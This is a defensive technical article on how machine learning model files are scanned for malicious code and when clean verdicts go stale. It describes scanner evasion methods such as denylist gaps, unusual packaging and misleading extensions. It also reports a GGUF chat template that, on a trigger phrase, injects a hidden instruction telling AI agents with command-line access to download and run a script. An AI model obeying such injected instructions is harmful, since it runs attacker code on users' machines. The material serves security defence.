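# Re-scanning machine learning model files when scanners, vulnerabilities and models change

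## How model files are scanned for malicious code

A machine learning model is stored as a set of model files. Most of the bytes are weights, the numbers that training produced. The rest are settings, templates and sometimes program code that other software needs to use the weights. Most organisations don't train every model they use, and download others from hubs, public sites where anyone can publish a model. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), which reports a scan of all of them.

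A downloaded model file can contain malicious code, and with some file formats that code runs as soon as someone loads the model. Organisations therefore check model files with a scanner, a program that looks for malicious or unsafe content, usually without loading the model. They usually keep the result and rely on it when they let people load the file later. But the result can go out of date because scanners improve, researchers find flaws in scanners and in the software that loads models, and the models themselves change. Re-scanning a file means running a scanner over its bytes again. When this is worth doing depends on what scanners examine and what they miss.

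These scans check for malicious code that runs on the computer of whoever loads a model, and for malware hidden in the model's files. They do not test whether the trained model behaves badly, for instance by giving sabotaged answers when its input contains a secret phrase.

### Why loading a model can run code

To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into bytes. A loader, such as PyTorch, Keras or llama.cpp, turns the bytes back into a model. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, has long relied on pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. Pickle can save almost any Python object because it stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python, called the pickle machine, carries out the instructions in order.

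Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* lists the five instructions in a pickle file that holds a single line of text. None of them imports or calls anything. The first two give the format version and the length of what follows. The third puts the text on a stack (a pile of values added and removed at the top). The fourth records the text for possible reuse, and the fifth stops the loading. Whatever is on top of the stack at the end is the loaded object.

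Models need more than that. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of a library that keeps a tensor, an array of numbers, in a separate file. On saving, pickle writes down the name of the library's own function for reading weights, together with the name of the file to read. On loading, the pickle machine works through these steps:

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does |
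|---|---|
| Two text instructions | Puts the library's name and the function's name on the stack |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both names off, imports the function and puts it on the stack |
| Text and grouping instructions | Puts the file name on the stack as the function's argument |
| REDUCE | Takes off the function and its argument, calls the function, and puts the resulting tensor on the stack |
| STOP | Returns the tensor to Python |

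This is also harmless, and legitimate models load this way every day. But the pickle machine doesn't restrict STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE to functions that build tensors. They can import and call any Python function on the computer, including functions that run operating-system commands. A pickle file can only name existing functions, not contain new ones, but this is a weak limit because Python comes with functions that execute any text as code. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive instructions into those that import, those that invoke and those that alter. A pickle file can use the last group to change objects outside the model, such as a table that Python uses later. Pickle is still in use despite these risks. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026.

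### What the other formats can carry

Formats such as safetensors and GGUF store data in a fixed layout and have no instructions for importing or calling functions, so they avoid the main danger of pickle, though not every danger.

Safetensors is the strictest of the common formats. A file consists of a header that describes the tensors, followed by the tensors themselves, and the loader rejects the file if the declared tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header. The header can also hold free text, and Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* points out that an attacker could store encoded material there. Another program would have to extract that material before it could have any effect.

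GGUF, the usual format for running language models locally, is less strict. A GGUF file contains a header, a metadata table, a table of tensors, padding and the weights, in that order. Loaders such as llama.cpp read only the byte ranges that the header points to, so an attacker can append a program after the last tensor without affecting how the model loads. Düzgün found two models on Hugging Face with a Windows trojan there. The trojan could not start by itself, so the attacker had also altered the models' chat templates so that the model's output would prompt the user to run a command that extracted the trojan from the file.

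A chat template is a small program, written in the template language Jinja2, that arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads. GGUF files store it in their metadata. Models in safetensors or PyTorch format keep the same kind of template in a separate file, so choosing safetensors for the weights does not remove it. Llama.cpp and similar programs render templates in a restricted engine that does not use Python, which blocks the older attacks that reached the operating system from a template. A malicious template can still do harm without that access. In other models that Düzgün examined, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template add a hidden instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

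Keras, another framework, lets developers add their own Python functions to a model as "Lambda layers", which both of its file types, .h5 and .keras, can store. Keras has a safe mode that restricts these layers. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in early 2025, that let a .keras file run code during loading even with safe mode on and without a Lambda layer.

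Malicious code can also sit outside the weights, in Python files in the model's repository. The model's configuration file can name these files, and if the user has agreed to run remote code, Hugging Face's software runs them before it reads any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog uncovered in November 2026. One of the malicious repositories had no weights, so an organisation that scans only weight files would have had nothing to scan. Hugging Face displayed no warning on that repository.

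### How scanners tell malicious files from harmless ones

Four open-source scanners appear often in the research. Picklescan reads pickle files, and Hugging Face uses it for its own pickle checks. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, covers pickle, Keras's H5 format and TensorFlow's SavedModel format. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, takes pickle files apart and checks what they import. ModelAudit, from Promptfoo, a maker of tools for testing AI systems, has more than 40 format-specific scanners, including ones for templates and configuration files. It also has a statistical check for unusual weights, which is off by default for large language models. All four can scan statically, meaning they read a file's instructions without running them. What they flag depends on their detection rules, which are the lists, signatures and checks used to identify suspicious content.

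The oldest kind of rule is the denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. ModelScan mainly uses one. A denylist is quick and easy to explain, but it can't be complete, because it would have to name every dangerous function in practically every Python library. Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, using a function that no denylist included, and that no scanner there flagged it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four scanners on 15 files that did the same harmful thing through different functions. ModelScan flagged 7 of them, picklescan 11, ModelAudit 14 and Fickling all 15.

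Denylists also flag harmless files. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found no malicious behaviour in any of them. Most were from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, and used Python's getattr function to rebuild the model. The function looks up a part of an object by name, which is also useful to attackers.

An allowlist instead names the functions that are safe and flags everything else. Fickling takes this approach. Trail of Bits built Fickling's machine learning allowlist by going through 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and keeping the innocuous imports. In the firm's own test, Fickling then caught every malicious file and cleared 99% of the safe ones. When Qin and colleagues tested Fickling, it flagged 99.6% of the benign models it could read. They used its default allowlist, which permits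 only a few basic Python functions, whereas Trail of Bits had used the longer one, and this probably explains the difference. Any allowlist will flag a safe model from an unfamiliar library, and someone then has to investigate.

Picklescan uses both a list of safe functions and a list of dangerous ones. Its treatment of functions on neither list causes many false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 benign models that it managed to scan, about a quarter. Their own scanner, DITTO, tries to avoid relying on function names. It follows a pickle file's instructions without executing the sensitive ones, records how the file would use each function, and passes that record to a language model to judge. On their benchmark, DITTO detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. However, the language model's answers can vary from one run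 to the next.

A scanner can check pickle instructions against a list only if it can reach them. A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive with pickle data inside, and other libraries compress pickle data in various ways. If the loader can open a format that the scanner cannot, the scanner doesn't examine the code inside. Ali and Case tried ten combinations of packaging and encoding, and ModelAudit, the best of the four scanners, detected the malicious code in five of them.

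The remaining approach is to run the model in isolation and watch what it does to the computer. Ali and Case's system, ModelShield, loads the model, feeds it made-up input of a suitable type, and records the requests the process makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It then compares these requests with 195 attack patterns. Changing the function or packaging does not alter the requests, so ModelShield caught every disguise in Ali and Case's tests. Digregorio and colleagues built a similar system that uses an allowlist. It lists what a model normally needs to do while loading, answering or training, and flags anything else.

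Running the model has a weakness of its own, which is that malicious code has to act during the test. Code that waits for a particular input or date may stay quiet, and so may code that needs a missing software package or a different operating system. The effect is visible when Ali and Case run all the tools on a collection of 84 malicious and 252 benign pickle models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled:

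| Tool | Basis for flagging | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 | 16 |
| Picklescan | Denylist and allowlist | 5 | 16 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 82 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and other checks | 2 | 91 |
| ModelShield | Behaviour in isolation | 37 | 0 |

Fickling did badly because it could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions, so its figures are weak evidence about allowlists. Of ModelShield's 37 misses, 23 were files that ran but did nothing harmful, most of them proof-of-concept files that print a line of text. Another nine needed Windows or missing packages, four were broken, and one contained nothing malicious.

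Ali and Case also ran ModelShield over 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. ModelScan detected 12 of these, picklescan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. That comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only malicious models that ModelShield detected. When they ran the static scanners over a subset of 10,000 models, the scanners together flagged 565. Of these, 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had caught only 5 of the 8. Ali and Case conclude that a robust defence needs both kinds of scanner, and their results support this.

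A restricted loader refuses operations outside an approved list while it reads the file, so it blocks a forbidden call that a scanner would only report. The best known is PyTorch's weights-only loader, which has been the default since version 2.6. Its list is short, and some benign models need operations that are not on it. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219, or 15.4%, had at least one model that the weights-only loader could not load. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, turn it off. Kellas and colleagues' own restricted loader, PickleBall, builds a separate list for each library from its source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in the collection but also refused about a fifth of the benign ones.

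### The scanners that Hugging Face runs

As of late 2026, Hugging Face shows results from five scanners on its file pages. One is ClamAV, a general open-source antivirus program, which checks every file at each commit (each saved change to a repository), according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has updated it to detect malicious code in the .pt and .pkl files that commonly hold pickled models, so Hugging Face's older warning that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks is out of date. Another scanner, the pickle import scan, uses picklescan. It lists the functions that a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones.

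The other three come from outside companies. Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, looks for pickle, Keras and other exploits in public repositories. When JFrog's scanner finds code in a model file, it also analyses what the code would do, which is meant to reduce false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. The latest addition, VirusTotal, runs files through many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would also appear on Hugging Face.

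A malicious model can still get past all five scanners. One of the 41 models that Ali and Case found opened a remote connection that let an attacker control the computer. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and been downloaded 108 times, but none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Its author had packed the pickle data in an old PyTorch archive format that scanners often fail to open.

### Identifying the file that was scanned

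A scan result is only useful if people can tell which file it belongs to, and file names are poor evidence of that. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Identical bytes always give the same hash, and changed bytes give a different one. After Düzgün published his findings, the German site KIberblick compared the hash of one of the malicious files with the hash listed for a model on Ollama, another distribution service (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). The hashes matched, so KIberblick had found the same file on a second site without downloading it.

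A model usually consists of several files, and a content hash identifies only one of them. A revision is a fixed state of the whole model repository, identified by its commit. Most people request a model by a mutable name, such as "main" or "latest", which can point to different files over time. The usage examples for picklescan, on PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* page, fetch models from addresses that contain "main". Someone who runs the same command a year later may scan different files, and a result recorded under "main" applies only to the files it pointed to on the day of the scan.

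## What a clean verdict says and what it depends on

A clean verdict means that a scanner completed its scan of a file and reported no security finding. The result depends on four things, so one can write a verdict as the output of a function:

*V*(file bytes, scanner version, detection rules, settings)

A second scan should give the same verdict unless any of the four inputs has changed, in which case the old verdict is stale and the new one may differ.

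A content hash identifies the file bytes, and the scanner version is the release of the program. Detection rules are harder to identify because they can change while the program stays the same. DITTO, for example, takes its list of safe functions from whichever version of PyTorch is on the machine, as Qin and colleagues explain. Upgrading PyTorch can therefore change DITTO's rules.

Settings include everything the user chooses or installs. Protect AI's *ModelScan* page notes that the scanner needs extra packages to read TensorFlow and H5 files. Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results* describes a commercial scanner in which each rule can block a model, only warn about it, or be off. So two organisations with the same scanner can get different results for the same file.

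Some scanners' verdicts also depend on the file's name. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded one malicious pickle file to Hugging Face under several names. The hub's pickle check flagged it under some extensions but labelled it "not a pickle" under others. But the verdicts of ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling did not change when researchers at eBay renamed files from five malicious families.

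Scanners that use a language model can also give different verdicts when nothing has changed. Qin and colleagues ran DITTO three times over the same files and got 20 false alarms in total. In seven of these, the language model described harmless behaviour but still answered "likely malicious". Changing the language model had a larger effect. DITTO missed 24 of 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano and none with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage.

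### Why a clean verdict does not make a file safe to load

A clean verdict is a different claim from "this file is safe to load." Whether a file is safe to load depends on the loader and its version, the options the user sets, the other packages on the machine, and the other files the loader reads at the same time. Most scanners have no information about these. Safety does not depend on the scanner, since a malicious file is equally dangerous whether or not a rule exists to detect it.

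A clean verdict also covers only the behaviour that the scanner's rules look for. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelTracer, a research scanner that lets a pickle file load and then examines what the file did. ModelTracer does not count reading or writing files as a sign of malice, so it missed models that read or wrote files in dangerous ways.

Later events can affect the verdict, the safety of loading, or both:

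| Later event | Effect on a new scan of the file | Effect on the safety of loading it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner's maker releases a new version | Changes the scanner version | None |
| The maker adds or removes rules | Changes the detection rules | None |
| An administrator turns a check on or off | Changes the settings | None |
| The publisher replaces the file | Changes the file bytes | May change it |
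| Someone alters another file in the repository | None | May change it |
| The organisation installs another version of the loader | Usually none | May change it |
| Researchers disclose a flaw in the loader | None until new rules cover the flaw | None by itself, but more attackers can now use the flaw |

A file that exploits a flaw in a loader was dangerous before anyone disclosed the flaw, and a clean verdict on it was wrong from the start. The disclosure only gives people a reason to doubt the verdict.

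### Five results that people call clean

When someone says that a model "came up clean", any of five things may have happened:

| Result | What happened | Whether another scan would help |
|---|---|---|
| Completed clean scan | The scanner examined the file and reported no security finding | Only after an input changes |
| Incomplete scan | The scanner crashed, ran out of time or reached no judgement | Possibly, if the cause was temporary |
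| Unsupported format | The scanner cannot read this kind of file | Only with another scanner, version or set of packages |
| Never scanned | No scanner has opened the file | Yes |
| Stale verdict | A scan finished, but the scanner, rules, file or loader has changed since | Often, though not if only the loader has changed |

Only the first is a current clean verdict. An unsupported format is a kind of incomplete scan, but it needs its own line because repeating the same scan won't fix it.

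Many scanners report these differences. ModelScan's exit code is 0 for a completed scan with no findings, 1 for a completed scan with findings, 2 for a failed scan and 3 if it received no supported files. Palo Alto Networks' scanner has a separate "ERROR" outcome for scans that reached no verdict, and also counts the files it skipped. General malware scanners make similar distinctions, though not always clearly. In OPSWAT's *Description of Scan Result Codes*, "Failed To Scan" has its own code, but "No Threats Found" also covers empty files.

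Other software can lose the distinction between a file that ModelScan did not examine and one that it found clean. The code in Docs.rs' *securegit 0.8.5* runs ModelScan and passes on a list of its findings. If ModelScan returns 3, the code passes on an empty list, as it would for a clean file.

A scanner's summary can mislead in the same way. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes a malicious file that picklescan could not parse because the scanner read one value more strictly than Python does. Picklescan printed an error, then a summary listing zero scanned files, zero infected files and zero dangerous functions. Python loaded the file and ran the malicious code. A program that checks only the number of infected files would accept this file.

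Combining several scanners does not help if none of them supports the file's format. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious files in .skops, a format for scikit-learn models that none of Hugging Face's scanners supported at the time. Picklescan's result was "not a pickle" and JFrog's was "not a model", while ClamAV and Protect AI's Guardian returned "No issue". Hugging Face shows the most severe label from any scanner, and here the final label was "Safe". With a vulnerable version of the Skops library, both files could open a command shell on the user's computer. Another of their test files stayed "Queued" in JFrog's scanner even after they uploaded it again, and never received a final label.

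Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many users would accept a "Safe" label without question.

A missing label is ambiguous too. Hugging Face explains that a file with no malware badge may be waiting for a scan, may be in the middle of one, or may have had a scan that failed. Some revisions never get a scan. Protect AI's public page for one small repository, *sikaro / repo_name*, lists six revisions. One has a scan date of 12 November 2024, and the other five are marked "Never scanned". Someone who sees that date but downloads one of the other five has no verdict on the revision they downloaded.

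### How often scanners reach no judgement

Tests of scanners usually report precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. Testers often calculate both only for the files that the scanner managed to judge. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, measured how much this leaves out. The researchers, who work at eBay, built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and sorted them into 145 families, so that renamed copies of a file would not count as separate evidence. Seventy families were malicious and 65 were benign. The remaining ten were deliberately broken and had no correct answer, which left 135 labelled families. They ran three scanners over every file:

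| Scanner | Labelled families judged (of 135) | Malicious families flagged (of 70) | Malicious families not judged | Benign families flagged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 (49.6%) | 22 | 48 | 0 |
| Fickling | 110 (81.5%) | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| ModelAudit | 135 (100%) | 70 | 0 | 60 |

ModelScan correctly classified all 67 families for which it returned a verdict, so its precision and recall on those families were both 100%. But it flagged only 22 of the 70 malicious families, because it returned no verdict on the other 48. An organisation that treated "no finding" as clean would have let all 48 through. Blocking everything without a completed clean scan would have stopped all 70, along with 20 harmless families for which ModelScan also returned no verdict. The 60-second time limit does not explain the failures, since 95% of ModelScan's runs finished within about 16 seconds.

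When used as a second scanner, both ModelAudit and Fickling flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had left unjudged. But ModelAudit also flagged all 20 harmless families that ModelScan had left unjudged, and Fickling flagged every harmless family it could judge. The 48 detections are therefore weaker evidence for adding a second scanner than they seem, because a scanner that flags nearly everything will also catch malicious files. Lan and colleagues point out that the warnings still have some use, because the harmless files did contain the kind of custom code that can be dangerous. Someone would still have to investigate each warning.

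The files were artificial, and the mix of malicious and benign files was very different from that on a real hub, so the 49.6% figure does not estimate how often ModelScan fails in practice. The figure is also specific to ModelScan 0.8.6, and Protect AI has since released 0.8.8.

In their study of DITTO, Qin and colleagues selected 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle data. Hugging Face had a valid pickle scan result for 8,859 of these files, and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

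That left 1,266 files without a valid result, which the researchers checked themselves, for example by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container. They found that 685 needed pickle to load, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. The 685 were about 7% of all 9,544 pickle-based files, and one of them came from an IBM Granite repository with 2.6 million downloads a month. The researchers inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious, but a user who relied on Hugging Face's labels could not have known this.

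They then added files from other sources, including Kellas and colleagues' collection, to make a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The error rates below count only the files that each scanner managed to judge:

| Scanner | Files judged (of 1,051) | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% |
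| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% |

Picklescan flagged 85 of the 92 malicious files and gave no verdict on the other seven, which used packaging that it could not open but a loader can. Its 0% therefore does not mean that it caught every malicious file. ModelScan gave seven malicious files a clean verdict and gave no verdict on another nine. DITTO avoids the packaging problem by letting the real loader unpack the file, then intercepting the pickle data before any of it runs. However, its results are the least independent in the table, because the same researchers built both the scanner and the benchmark.

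ModelScan returned a verdict on 79% of the files here and on half of the labelled families in eBay's benchmark. The two collections are very different, so an organisation can't assume that either figure applies to its own models. To find its own figure, it would have to count its incomplete scans.

### Stale verdicts can be right and fresh ones can be wrong

A stale verdict is one that nobody has checked under current conditions, and it may well be correct. Malicious models were rare in Ali and Case's scan of Hugging Face, so an old clean verdict on a randomly chosen model is very likely to be right. The danger lies in the few files that attackers built to pass the scanners of the day. A better scanner is also most likely to change the verdict on these files.

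A clean verdict can be wrong on the day of the scan. Qin and colleagues made two malicious files that alter one of Python's internal lookup tables and then use it to reach a dangerous function without naming that function directly. ModelScan finished scanning both files and reported no issues. Scanning them again with the same version and rules would give the same wrong result.

Ali and Case looked into why ModelScan did not flag nine files labelled malicious in Kellas and colleagues' collection. Some used functions missing from its denylist. Others produced their malicious code only while running, or contained an early end marker at which ModelScan stopped reading. One of the nine, a RoBERTa-family language model, was not malicious. The collection had mislabelled it, so ModelScan's clean verdict was correct. Qin and colleagues removed what appears to be the same file from their benchmark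 after inspecting it and running it in isolation.

### Cases that test the definitions

A new scanner version may flag a file in which an old version found nothing, even though the file's bytes are identical. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different inputs to *V*. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company added four detection modules after its partnership with Hugging Face began in October 2024. One looks for archives that can write files outside their intended folder. A clean verdict from before that module was added is no evidence about this kind of attack.

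A newer verdict is not always more accurate. After a Keras flaw was disclosed, Protect AI added rules that covered it, and Guardian flagged Digregorio and colleagues' test file for that flaw. But in the same tests, Guardian's rule for Lambda layers marked a harmless .keras model as suspicious and passed a malicious one. A change from clean to flagged is a reason to investigate the file, not proof that it is malicious.

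If a publisher replaces a file but keeps its name, a verdict stored by name becomes stale. A verdict stored by content hash stays valid for the old file, and the new file has no verdict until it is scanned. Scan records still use names, and Palo Alto Networks gives "main" as an example value for the model version field.

A model's files can even change between the check and the load. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes such a flaw in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers checked a model's files for custom code during the download and later loaded the model from a cached folder. The folder's contents could change in between, so code that had never passed the check could run.

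OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records a flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loader. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even though the user had asked for weights only. Version 2.6.0 fixed this. A scanner that doesn't check the installed PyTorch version gives such a file the same verdict on a machine running 2.5.1 as on one running 2.6.0, although the file is dangerous only on the first.

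Upgrading a loader can introduce a vulnerability, as happened with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports that the vulnerable code first appeared in version 4.56.0 and remained until version 5.3.0. It could do harm only if the optional "kernels" package was also installed. With that package installed, upgrading from an earlier release to 4.56.0 therefore made some previously harmless files dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives a wider range, listing every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security found the flaw and traced it to a particular code change, so its narrower range is probably right.

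The same Transformers flaw shows why a clean verdict on the weights doesn't cover the whole model. An attacker could leave the weights untouched and add one entry to the configuration file that made Transformers download and run code from a different repository, even if the user had refused to run remote code. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a related flaw in version 5.2.0, in which a LightGlue model's configuration file could override the user's refusal.

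In both cases the clean verdict on the weights file is correct, but loading the model is still dangerous. A verdict on a model therefore has to cover every file that the loader reads, all from the same revision. If any of those scans is incomplete, the model does not have a clean verdict. For the first flaw, even scanning every file in the model's repository would have missed the malicious code unless a rule recognised the suspicious entry in the configuration file, because that file contained only the name of the other repository, where the code was stored.

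## How scanner upgrades change earlier verdicts

Scanner makers release new versions often. Picklescan's maintainer published 20 versions between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026, according to the dates on piwheels' *picklescan* page. HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, published 21 between June 2024 and September 2025, and at least 16 of those changed what the scanner detects, according to its *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025). An organisation that keeps clean verdicts for a year will hold many from outdated versions. How much doubt an upgrade casts on them depends on whether it added detection rules, corrected how the scanner reads files, or added support for new formats.

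### Three kinds of upgrade

A new detection rule lets a scanner flag something that it could already read. HiddenLayer added rules for four more functions in pickle files in July 2024 and for another three that September. Rules like these can change the verdict only on files that use one of the newly listed functions. The old scan read the function's name in those files but had no rule against it.

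A parsing fix puts more verdicts in doubt, because the old version may have misread the file. Picklescan 0.0.12, released in September 2023, began to handle a pickle instruction that earlier versions did not, according to the changelog on Safety's *Picklescan* page. If an old version overlooked an import, its list of the file's imports is incomplete, and the organisation can't rely on that list to decide which files to re-scan. It has to scan the bytes of every file that the old version might have misread.

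Support for new formats mostly affects files that had no verdict. According to Safety, Picklescan gained support for PyTorch files in version 0.0.3. HiddenLayer's scanner added GGUF in July 2024 and .skops in December 2024. An organisation that recorded such files as unsupported only has to scan them for the first time, but one that recorded them as clean has verdicts that were not based on a scan.

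An upgrade can also let a scanner check inside files it has already marked clean. In November 2024, HiddenLayer's scanner began unpacking ZIP files up to three levels deep, so an earlier clean verdict on a ZIP file may not cover the files nested inside it.

In February 2025, HiddenLayer stopped reporting .json and .py files as unsupported, so users saw fewer errors, but the scanner still did not scan those files. A month later, HiddenLayer added a rule that checks config.json for instructions to load code or model files from elsewhere. Repositories that came up clean in February had not been checked for these instructions.

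Open-source scanners differ greatly in the formats they read. In March 2026, Chhabria, in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, counted about two format categories for Fickling, four for picklescan, eight for ModelScan and 42 for ModelAudit. Chhabria works for Promptfoo, which makes ModelAudit, and chose the categories, but the gap is large enough that switching scanners can have the same effect as an upgrade that adds formats. Chhabria describes a TFLite model on Hugging Face that contained four operations for reading files, writing files and running code. Picklescan and ModelScan cannot read TFLite, a format for phones and other small devices. Three other scanners reported no issue, while ModelAudit flagged all four operations.

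### Picklescan's mistakes and the versions that fixed them

Researchers have examined picklescan more closely than most scanners, partly because Hugging Face uses it. Chhabria counted more than 60 published security advisories for it. Many of these flaws also have a record in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* gives a total of 58 such records since 2025. stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* page describes 22 of them, published up to 21 June 2026. Sorted by the kind of mistake, they look like this:

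| Mistake | CVE records | Fixing versions |
|---|---|---|
| The denylist lacked a dangerous function or module | 13 | 0.0.21, 0.0.25, 0.0.28, 0.0.30, 0.0.33, 0.0.35, 1.0.1, 1.0.4 |
| Picklescan recognised a listed function only in its plainest form | 2 | 0.0.31, 1.0.1 |
| Picklescan relied on the file extension | 2 | 0.0.22, 0.0.31 |
| Picklescan handled ZIP archives differently from PyTorch | 3 | 0.0.23, 0.0.31 |
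| Picklescan stopped early after a parsing error | 1 | 0.0.27 |
| Picklescan misread the marker that identifies a PyTorch file | 1 | 1.0.3 |

Fifteen of the 22 concern the rules, and seven concern how picklescan opens or reads files. A clean verdict from version 0.0.28, which was current in late August 2025, predates the fixes for 15 of the 22.

Most of the functions missing from the denylist could run commands, but some could only read or write files. Fixes also vary in breadth. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1785* (2026), on a flaw fixed in 0.0.33, recommends replacing entries for single functions with entries for whole modules. One gap closed in 1.0.4 had the highest possible severity score because the missing function can look up any other function by name, so an attacker could use it to reach everything else on the denylist.

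The parsing error fixed in 0.0.27 was a counting mistake that made picklescan search slightly too short a range when it looked back through a file for the name of an imported function. This could cause an exception that made picklescan miss malicious content. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) lists ModelScan and Hugging Face's online pickle scanners as affected too. ModelScan's developers have copied changes from picklescan before, as a changelog kept by Safety shows for version 0.8.1. An advisory about picklescan can therefore be a reason to doubt ModelScan's verdicts, which upgrading picklescan does not correct.

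JFrog found three of the flaws in the table, reported them on 29 June 2025 and described them in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed all three. JFrog dates the fix to 2 September, but piwheels dates the release to 8 September, which is the date that matters to users who install published versions.

The first, CVE-2025-10155, arose because picklescan used a file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch looks at the contents. When the extension didn't match the contents, picklescan could fail on a file that PyTorch loaded normally. CVE-2025-10156 involved the checksums that ZIP archives use to detect damage. Picklescan failed on an archive with a wrong checksum, but PyTorch is normally built without that check and loads the archive.

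These two flaws produced errors, so an organisation that recorded those errors as incomplete scans and refused to load the files has no clean verdict to withdraw. JFrog recommends this policy and advises removing a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason. Clean verdicts are in doubt at organisations that looked only for reported infections. Promptfoo has since published a separate pickle scanner that reduces this risk. It downgrades the verdict after a timeout, a parser error or a partly read file, according to PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* page.

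CVE-2025-10157 was a flaw that stopped picklescan from applying a denylist entry for a module to that module's submodules. As a result, picklescan labelled imports from those submodules "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". It does not count suspicious imports as issues, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25456 · Pypi · Picklescan* (2026). An organisation that saved only the number of issues would have recorded zero and kept no record of the suspicious import, which appeared in the full output.

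### A flaw fixed in August 2025 and catalogued in July 2026

Many security teams act when a new CVE record appears, but for picklescan that can be very late. Version 0.0.28 added a missing denylist entry for a function in PyTorch. Both piwheels and Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* page date this release to 22 August 2025. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71353* (2026), the CVE record appeared on 4 July 2026, 316 days later.

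A team that waited for this record before re-scanning would have relied on verdicts from 0.0.27 or earlier for 316 days after a better version was available. The delay isn't apparent from the record's number, which contains "2025". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71366* (2026) shows that a second flaw fixed in 0.0.28 also got its record on 4 July. CraftedSignal (2026), a security alert feed, warned of another picklescan flaw the same day.

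The flaw was public throughout this time. GitLab's *GHSA-86cj-95qr-2p4f* (2025) dates the GitHub advisory to 22 August 2025, the day of the release. Teams that followed GitHub advisories or picklescan's releases could have re-scanned at once. Attackers could read the advisory too, so teams that waited for a CVE before re-scanning were more exposed after August than before.

The figure of 316 days assumes that a team waits for the record of each flaw separately. Some teams would instead respond to any picklescan record by installing the newest version and re-scanning everything. Such a team would have picked up the 0.0.28 fix much sooner:

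| Date | Event | Days after the release of 0.0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Version 0.0.28 and the GitHub advisory appear | 0 |
| 17 September 2025 | CVE records appear for JFrog's three flaws | 26 |
| 17 June 2026 | The next picklescan records in stack.watch's list appear | 299 |
| 4 July 2026 | The CVE record for the 0.0.28 flaw appears | 316 |

Only by luck, the flaws JFrog found would have prompted this team to install 0.0.31, which includes the 0.0.28 fix, after 26 days. The team would then have had no reason to upgrade for nine months, while picklescan's maintainer released nine more versions. Version 0.0.33, released in that period, closed four of the denylist gaps in stack.watch's list, and the team would have learned of them 173 days late.

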